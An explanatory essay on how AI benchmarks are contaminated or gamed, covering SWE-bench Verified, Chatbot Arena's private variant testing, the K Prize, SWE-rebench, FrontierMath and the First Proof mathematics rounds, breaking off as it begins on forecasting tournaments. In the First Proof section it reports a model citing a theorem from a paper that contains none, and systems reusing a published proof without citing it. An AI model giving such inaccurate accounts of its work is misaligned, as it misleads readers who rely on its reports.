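Programmers report and fix bugs in public every day, so software could supply a steady stream of new test questions, as protein laboratories do for CASP. But SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability after its release in 2024, consists of bugs that programmers had already fixed, and anyone can download it. Contamination and faulty marking eventually made its scores hard to interpret. In 2025 a prize competition tried to improve on the benchmark by collecting its questions after entries had closed. The public constantly supplied new questions to Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of chatbots, but companies could test many versions of a model there in private and publish only one score.

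### A test made from old bug fixes

Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A programmer has already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

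Software then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the model has fixed the bug. The second set already passes on the old code and is run again to check that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Some of these tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task. The company kept 500 and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests were faulty, and models had memorised some of the answers.

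### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow, because they required details that a correct fix does not need. For example, one issue was a request for a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints. The programmer who fixed it wrote a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name. The name does not appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

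In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for more than the task described. For example, one pull request had fixed three separate problems in a mathematical function, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were difficult for its model. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would be 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

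If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% in its *SWE-bench Verified* ranking as of 1 September 2026. That is 485 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have memorized the fixes or be good at guessing which names a project's programmers would choose. Some of the tasks may also have been possible to pass honestly, since OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible".

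The results by difficulty are just as hard to interpret. Vals AI sorts the tasks by how long they should take. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, solved 88% of those under 15 minutes but only 40% of the 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour group. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from August 2026, solved 97% of the short tasks and all 42 of the long ones. Models became much better at long tasks between those dates, but a model that had memorized the answers would also do as well on long tasks as on short ones.

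### Answers that models had memorised

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called edit_only. The issue description did not explicitly specify this parameter, but the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the web software involved, had added it in about version 4.1.

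The company then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the reference fix and could vary its questions over 15 turns to try to elicit it. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the fix.

All three models could reproduce material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced one reference fix from a short fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from the code that another fix had changed. Gemini gave details of an issue and its fix, including the exact line numbers, from the task's identification code alone.

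These examples prove that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized. Word-for-word copying was rare in the results that developers submitted to the benchmark's own ranking. When a member of the SWE-bench team compared those submissions with the reference fixes, an average of 6.7% matched exactly, and no normal submission exceeded 13%. Some short fixes would match by coincidence, but the comparison would not detect a model that had memorized only the name of a function and wrote the rest of the code itself.

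Models can also find the answers during the test. A project's later history contains the fix that a person wrote, so Epoch AI deletes all history after the issue's date and cuts off network access.

Faulty tests make memorisation more useful. On the get_annotation task, a skilled programmer who has never seen the fix will probably fail, while a weaker one who remembers the name can pass. Testers can prevent memorisation by keeping the tasks secret or using only new bugs, but a narrow test on a new bug would still reject correct fixes. Someone therefore also has to check the tests, which took OpenAI several rounds of expert review.

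### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, a visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The ranking seems well protected because voters don't know which model is which, and the questions are always new, so companies can't memorise them in advance.

The organisers turn the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the scale that Chatbot Arena uses, if model A leads model B by d points, the chance that a voter prefers A is

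P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means about 53%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model at once under false names. Between January and March 2025 they traced 27 such variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate ranking for models that handle images. The companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped, and the researchers could not see those scores. They could therefore show that Meta had the opportunity to cherry-pick, but not how much it had gained.

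Two copies of the same model, submitted under different names to measure the effect of luck alone, scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

The organisation behind the ranking, then called LMArena, disputed much of the study. It argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it submits many variants and keeps the highest score.

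LMArena also pointed out that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every company could test models under them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had questioned LMArena about how it treated Cohere's models. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

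### The best of 27

The size of the bias depends on the number of variants and the precision of each score. Suppose a company tests n equally good variants, and each measured score has an independent random error with standard error σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the n scores will on average exceed the true level by about

σ × Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375) / (n + 0.25))

Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the normal curve below which a given proportion of scores fall, measured in standard errors from the mean. For 27 variants, the proportion is 26.625 / 27.25 ≈ 0.977, and the corresponding point is 2.0. The best of 27 equally good variants will therefore score about two standard errors too high on average.

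The scores of the two identical copies each had a margin of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the best of 27 would gain about 20 points by luck, more than the gap between the two copies.

The study itself suggests a larger effect, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 scores is expected to be about 2.25 standard errors too high, so this estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points for 27 variants. More votes reduce the standard error, which may account for much of the difference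 between 10 and 20 points.

In practice the variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real, and LMArena argued that helping companies find their best model is useful. If the variants' true quality has a standard deviation of about 10 points and the standard error is also 10, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points. The best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be luck.

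New votes can separate a model's lucky gain in the private test from its real ability. If the organisers add 1,000 new votes to 1,000 from the private test, half of the lucky gain remains. If they discard the private votes and start again, as the earthquake testing centres did for each new submission, none of it remains.

Private testing also helps companies tune their models to the ranking, because they receive some of the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they trained a small model on different mixtures of data, more Arena data raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not show how human voters would respond. The objection is fair, but such tuning would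 still work on new questions as long as visitors kept asking similar ones.

### Llama 4 and the new rules

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its head of generative AI cited a score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta disclosed in fine print that this version was "optimized for conversationality" and was not the one it had released to the public.

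LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. According to its statement on Willison's blog, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version to the ranking. That version was in 32nd place on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder warned that neighbouring models often had very close scores, so a small difference could move a model many places.

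This problem was separate from the 27 private tests. Even if Meta had tested only one variant, readers would have seen a score for a model they could not use. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that LeCun had recently said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama. He may therefore not have had first-hand knowledge.

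Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from April 2026. A company that gets a score for a model just before releasing it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two versions differ. Once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

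Companies can still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. If a company then releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. The policy does not specify how many votes are enough or whether the earlier ones still count. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including a public limit on the number of variants tested at a time, such as three, and permanent publication of every score. CASP limits each group's entries in a similar way. Without such a limit, or a published count of the variants, readers of Arena's ranking can't correct for the number of attempts.

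### The K Prize

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, wanted to know how models would do on SWE-bench if they could not have seen the answers. In December 2024 he announced the K Prize, offering $1 million for the first open-source system to solve more than 90% of a new version of the benchmark. Entrants had to submit complete systems, with open code and open model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The organisers would collect the test tasks only after the deadline.

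Entries for the first round closed on 12 March 2025. Konwinski's *K Prize round one closed; what's next* reported that 616 teams had taken part and that work on the test set would now begin. The organisers used only GitHub issues from after the deadline, so nobody could have trained a model on these tasks or adjusted an entry after seeing them. This is close to the arrangement at the earthquake testing centres.

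The results came out in July 2025, and Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won the $50,000 first prize by solving 7.5% of the tasks. At the time, the best scores were 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 34% on the full SWE-bench, according to All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results*. The gap between 75% and 7.5% does not by itself show that nine-tenths of the higher score came from contamination. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* encouraged that reading by reporting that "top AI models" had solved just 7.5% of the tasks.

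The competition did not include the top models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and so could not have entered them. Entries also had to run offline with limited computing power, which favoured small models, as Konwinski acknowledged in a July 2025 news report, *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*. The 7.5% and 75% scores therefore come from different models, using different amounts of computing power on different tasks. Konwinski did not know how much of the gap was due to contamination and how much to the difficulty of the new tasks.

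Small open models also did badly on the old benchmark. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved only 4.9% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools. A score of 7.5% on new tasks is not surprising for a model of that kind, even if contamination had no effect.

To measure contamination, the organisers would have had to run the same entries on both the old tasks and the new ones, with the same tools and computing limits. They would also have needed evidence that the two sets were equally difficult, for example from programmers who had seen neither.

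No one claimed the $1 million prize in the first round. Konwinski planned further rounds, but by April 2026 the Laude Institute, which he founded, had not listed any in its updates.

### The same models on old and new tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues at the cloud-computing company Nebius came closer to a fair comparison. They built an automatic system that collects recent bug fixes from GitHub and turns them into tasks. It started with about 450,000 pull requests and produced more than 21,000 tasks, from which the group selected 294 for its first benchmark. Every model used the same tools and instructions, and the group ran each one five times to average out luck. They compared several open models on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025.

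| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 35% |

The published percentages are consistent with a set of 105 new tasks. With that many tasks, DeepSeek's score of 21.3% has a standard error of about four points. Its 18-point drop is therefore much too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the two-point drop for Qwen2.5 72B.

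Contamination may explain part of DeepSeek's drop, but the new tasks were probably harder or less fair. Engineers had removed many bad tasks from SWE-bench Verified by hand, whereas Badertdinov and colleagues relied on software. They trained a language model to judge whether a task's tests were sound, and it agreed with human reviewers 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. The group accepts that some of its tasks may be impossible to solve from the description, which would lower every model's score even without contamination.

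### Refreshed tests in 2026

The group turned the project into a public ranking, also called SWE-rebench, with new tasks each month. It flags any result that includes tasks dated before the model's release. The human fixes are already public when the models are tested, so the group turns off web search where it can. For a model released before the tasks existed, the ranking works like a delayed prospective test.

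The protection is weaker for newer models. The February 2026 ranking includes a version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March, after the last of the February tasks. Its training data probably stopped well before February, but outsiders can't verify that.

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. Claude's published margin of error, 0.66 points, covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. A different set of 57 tasks could easily have changed the score by six points. Sixteen models scored within seven points of the leader, a difference of about four tasks, so their exact order means little.

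Scores from different months are even harder to compare. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, rose from 37.9% in January to 58.5% in February. A related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, rose from 43.8% to 57.4% and fell behind K2.5. The tasks were new, but SWE-rebench had also changed its rules. It removed a limit of 80 steps per task and stopped showing models a worked example. For some tasks, it also began supplying the names of functions that the tests call, which addresses the fault in the get_annotation task.

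These changes probably made the test fairer, but they also made it impossible to tell how much of the increase came from easier tasks. The organisers could have found out by running a few models on the February tasks under both the old and new rules. Keeping a fixed set of older models in the ranking would help in the longer run. Seismologists can compare periods because they still score the unchanged HKJ forecast, whereas SWE-rebench regularly drops older models.

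Other developers write new tasks, so that no public fix exists for a model to reproduce from its training data or look up. According to AI Engineer (2026), the data company Datacurve commissioned 113 such tasks, in five programming languages, for the DeepSWE benchmark. This costs more than collecting old fixes, and the tasks have to stay secret to remain useful, as with mathematicians' sealed tests.

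Newer tests can also show differences that an older one no longer shows. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 scored 97% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 88.6%, an improvement of about 9%. On Senior SWE-Bench, a more demanding benchmark, Snorkel AI (2026) found that Opus 5 solved 62.1% of tasks on the first attempt, which it described as a 40% improvement over Opus 4.8.

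## Research mathematics with unpublished answers

Mathematicians often prove a result months before they publish it, so they already have questions suitable for a secret test. Secret coding tasks have to be written specially, because programmers publish their bug fixes. In 2026 a group of mathematicians used unpublished results to test AI models in a project called First Proof, which had three rounds, each with different rules. FrontierMath, an earlier benchmark of unpublished problems, drew criticism over its funding.

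### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from several hundred problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Each answer is a number or a formula, so software can mark it. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of the problems and solutions. This gave one competitor a possible advantage that readers of its scores could not measure. After critics objected, Epoch AI held back a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI does not receive. If a company's model does much better on the problems the company has than on the held-back ones, readers have reason to suspect contamination.

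In July 2025 the best score on Tier 4, the hardest level, was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's access to some of the problems can hardly explain that score, because a model that misses only about one problem in forty must also have solved most of those the company had not seen. But the benchmark checks only final answers, so a model can get a problem right with a shaky argument that falls short of the proof a mathematician needs.

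### February 2026: ten questions and no referees

First Proof presents ten questions that eleven mathematicians took from their own research. For each, they had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. Most were lemmas, or intermediate steps in larger works. One question was, roughly, whether every network contains a sizeable group of points with only weak links between them.

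The organisers published the questions on 5 February with the answers encrypted, and revealed the answers on 13 February. In the meantime, anyone could try any system on them. They asked for complete transcripts but enforced no rules and graded nothing. Tamara Kolda, who contributed one of the questions, reports in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that two public systems solved two of the ten in the team's own tests.

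OpenAI did better with an internal model that was still in training. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. It had at first counted a sixth, but withdrew that judgement after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

OpenAI's staff had helped the model by sometimes suggesting that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. After hearing from experts, they also asked it to expand parts of some proofs. They ran successive versions of the model as training went on, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts, which tends to raise a score.

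The blog that carried Kolda's article called this human input "strictly against the rules". Scientific American also reported that the rules barred human mathematical input, and that several other entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and models. OpenAI did disclose the help within a week and conceded that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. The organisers had called the round an experiment, not a benchmark. Still, nobody could tell how much of the work the model had done. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences also reported that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check.

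### June 2026: the organisers run the test

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which the organisers ran every system themselves. Each entrant submitted a program that had to read ten problems and return ten written proofs within 24 hours, without human contact. The organisers ran it on a fresh cloud server and published the logs. The earthquake testing centres ran daily forecasts in much the same way. In First Proof, however, the AI models stayed on their developers' computers, so the organisers had to trust the companies to supply the same models that the public used.

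Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times and have them check the work. A team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built ProofCouncil, and a team from the University of California, Los Angeles, built Moonshot. Both mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

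ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because OpenAI's servers kept failing, which left 39 solutions. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and about 30 specialists met at Harvard for two days to judge them. Two or three referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two grades counted as a pass. Referees who hesitated between minor and major revisions were to choose minor if a competent mathematician could repair the error without anyone having to check the repair.

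Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* called this threshold "somewhat murky" and gave the best system six or seven out of ten. But according to the grades collected in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), all the referees of a solution agreed on whether it met the threshold in 38 of 39 cases. The referees could ask each other mathematical questions during the meeting, so their opinions were not fully independent. The editors who made the final decisions also knew which system had written each solution, although they published the referees' reports alongside their verdicts.

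ProofCouncil passed on six problems, Moonshot and ChatGPT on five each, and Momus on one, after software faults had corrupted part of its run. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. On a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil found a new argument and proved an intermediate result stronger than the human authors' own. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT cited a theorem almost identical to the statement it had to prove, attributing it to an earlier paper by the problem's author that contains no such theorem. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting the author's published proof of a related result, and two of them did not cite it.

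No group of mathematicians took the test that *Nature* reported under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Each problem came from someone who had already solved it, so the human score was ten out of ten by construction. The human effort also varied widely, from a few hours on one problem to the four or five months that Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent on another. Moonshot and ChatGPT each solved Greene and McCoy's problem essentially flawlessly within a day.

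### Leaks, screening and absent models

The organisers had to show candidate problems to AI models before the test, to check that the models could understand the questions and that the answers were not already in the literature. In the February round, the chats stayed on Google's servers for three days and on OpenAI's for 30, and OpenAI then entered that round. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI looked at the chats, but outsiders could not check.

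For the June round, contributors could discuss their problems with a model only under zero data retention, meaning the provider agrees not to store the prompts or replies. This safeguard depends on the provider honoring the agreement. Contributors also had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September.

The contributors gave each candidate problem to versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. None of the models solved any of the ten problems that went into the test. The organisers dropped two others after the models found published results that led quickly to the answer. Gilbert reports in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 questions in the early stages.

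This screening lowers the scores of the screened models and of anything built on them. Momus relied on a model that had already failed on all ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not screened because it was not available with zero data retention, so its lead over Momus may be partly due to the selection. The effect on the overall scores was probably modest. If the two rejected problems had been kept and ProofCouncil had solved both, its score would have been 8 out of 12, or 67% instead of 60%. But the organisers had also asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight, so the results don't show how often a model can handle the routine steps in a mathematician's work.

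The organisers admitted only publicly available models, because they wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use. According to Castelvecchi, this excluded Google's specialised system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers turned down offers to test internal models. The scores were therefore a lower bound on what the companies could do in June. An unreleased OpenAI model had already disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May.

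First Proof had no funding for its February round but later asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems it was considering. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave money, although Anthropic did not enter in June. The organisers spent the donations on creating problems and assessing solutions, which included small research grants for the referees. None of the money went to board members. Unlike OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, the donations did not come with access to the problems. A referee who doesn't know which company's model wrote a proof can't easily favour a donor. The money could more easily influence decisions made without blinding, such as which systems to admit and how to announce the results.

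### October 2026: penalties for wrong answers

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that referees in the October round scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system gains on average only by submitting proofs that are more likely right than wrong. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. A mathematician who has to check every proof might prefer such a system to one that always gives an answer.

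The table shows the results of both controlled rounds. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of similar problems that each system would solve.

| Round | System | Main model | Solved out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 26–88% |
| June | Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 19–81% |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 19–81% |
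| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0–45% |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 55–100% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 35–93% |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 12–74% |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 7–65% |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0–31% |

Each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June, and ProofCouncil's cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888. Citation remained a weakness, as only four of Astra's ten solutions were judged to have adequate citations.

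First Proof (2026) announced in its press release that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model had each solved two more problems than in June, but the published grades imply three more for ProofCouncil. The release's figure would fit if ProofCouncil's June score included the problem it lost to the server failure. The organisers had thought it might well have solved that problem. The release understates ProofCouncil's progress only slightly, but readers should be able to rely on the June score as published.

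### How little ten problems can settle

The intervals in the table are wide because ten is a small number. For a score of 6 out of 10, the lower limit is the success rate p at which a system would solve six or more problems only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k = 6 to 10

This gives a lower limit of p ≈ 0.26. The upper limit, about 0.88, is the rate at which the system would solve six or fewer problems only 2.5% of the time. ProofCouncil's June result is therefore consistent with a system that solves anywhere from about a quarter to seven-eighths of such problems. The organisers would need about 92 problems to narrow the margin to ten percentage points either way. With three referees per problem, as in June, that would take more than 270 referees.

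The rise from five to seven for OpenAI's model is weak evidence of progress by itself. If the two models were equally good and solved 12 of the 20 problems in total, the later one would get seven or more of the 12 about a third of the time. The October problems were also different and had longer proofs, and the scoring had changed. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro again on the October problems would have given a direct comparison, much as the unchanged HKJ forecast does for earthquakes.

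Ten problems are enough to show a very large difference between two systems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems that Humanize, the system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, did not, and Humanize solved none that Astra missed. If the two were equally good, the probability that Astra would be the one to solve all seven would be (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. First Proof concluded that open-weight systems in general are far behind, which may well be true, but the test included only one, and a different harness might have produced better results with the same model.

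All these calculations assume that the problems were drawn at random from a larger pool, but the organisers chose them by hand for balance and difficulty. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on randomly sampled conjectures. This makes it clearer what the success rate refers to, though nobody knows the answers in advance.

The organisers also cannot reuse their problems to build a larger sample. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports ten passes out of ten on the June problems for its own system, Ansatz, which ran in September, three months after the answers became public. The researchers blocked web access, but they used their own grading, gave two problems extra time and counted one partial solution as a pass. Their result may reflect real ability, but it is not comparable with the June scores. First Proof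 plans a fourth round with new problems for January 2027.

### Lemmas and famous theorems

The First Proof scores look modest beside the theorems that AI proved in the same months. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

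A model from a family of systems that proves such theorems can still fail on three short problems out of ten. The large projects used far more computing power than First Proof's entrants, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach. The people running those projects could also choose the problem and keep trying. First Proof measures how often a public system succeeds in one unaided run on problems that someone else chose.

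A proof of a famous theorem doesn't show how often an AI system succeeds, because readers see only the problems it solved. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented "a selection of ten results", whereas First Proof's organisers fix their ten problems before any system has tried them. OpenAI's October release was more informative because the number of problems attempted is known. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release contained results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company had given its model, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, about 6% of the total, but had withdrawn three proofs by the time that paper was written. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system solved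 9 of 353 open problems from Erdős's collection, or 2.5%. None of these rates is comparable with First Proof's, because nobody had yet solved the open problems and some may be too hard for anyone to solve.

Reporting only the successful attempts does not weaken a proved theorem. A model that guesses on enough multiple-choice tests will eventually pass one by luck, but a false proof cannot pass a computer check by luck. One correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that the people and models involved could find it, however many other attempts failed. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat benchmark accuracy and open research claims as different achievements rather than steps on a single scale. They add that a computer check does not show who contributed what.

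### Did unpublished work reach the companies?

Even when a mathematical problem has no published answer, researchers may have an unpublished proof or a promising method. If word of it reaches an AI company, the company's staff or models can skip much of the search. Two disputes in 2026 concerned this form of contamination.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing about unpublished work that Buckmaster was doing with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool, but OpenAI says prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Live Science and KDnuggets report both positions in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026).

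The other dispute concerns biology. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

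The companies' replies mainly rule out two routes, training on users' chats and staff reading private material. Both replies could be true even if someone at the company had heard which direction looked promising and steered the agents towards it. Independent discovery is also plausible, since researchers working on the same problem with the same literature often arrive at the same idea. Both disputes cast doubt on how much the AI found unaided, but not on the Navier–Stokes proof or the enzyme system.

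Complete prompts and logs, starting with the first instruction, would help outsiders judge how much people guided the models. First Proof publishes such logs for every system it tests. OpenAI released prompts for only ten of its 372 October results, according to Leech and colleagues. Researchers can protect their unpublished work by using AI services with zero data retention, but colleagues could still discuss the work with others.

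## AI forecasts of events that have not happened

AI systems can be tested on next month's inflation figure without anyone having to keep the answer secret, because nobody knows it yet. First Proof's organisers, by contrast, had to keep their answers from the companies they were testing, and outsiders could not be sure that nothing had leaked. Since 2024 two organisations have run regular tournaments in which AI systems put probabilities on future events. These are the closest match in AI to the earthquake testing centres. By 2026 the best systems were roughly level with expert human forecasters in both, although in one the experts had made their forecasts two years earlier.

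### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. Its software collects questions every night from nine sources, as Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *ForecastBench*. Four of the sources are websites where people bet on events or forecast them, such as Polymarket and Manifold. They supply "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other five are datasets of things like share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. The software uses a template to turn these into "dataset questions", such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a given month.

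ForecastBench holds a new round every two weeks, with 500 questions, half of each kind. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, gives the timetable. The software draws the questions ten days ahead. AI teams receive them at midnight and must submit their forecasts before the next midnight, which leaves little time to answer by hand. The institute publishes the forecasts a day later, so nobody can revise them after the event. But unlike the earthquake centres, outsiders can't check which model produced a forecast, because the teams run their own systems.

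For each dataset question, entrants make forecasts for up to eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. The software checks the latest version of each database every night to see which events have happened, so a later correction to the data can change a result. Jackson's model earthquake prediction avoided this by specifying the date on which to consult the catalogue.

In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) answered questions from a set of 200. The institute uses the median forecast of each group for comparison.

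### FutureEval

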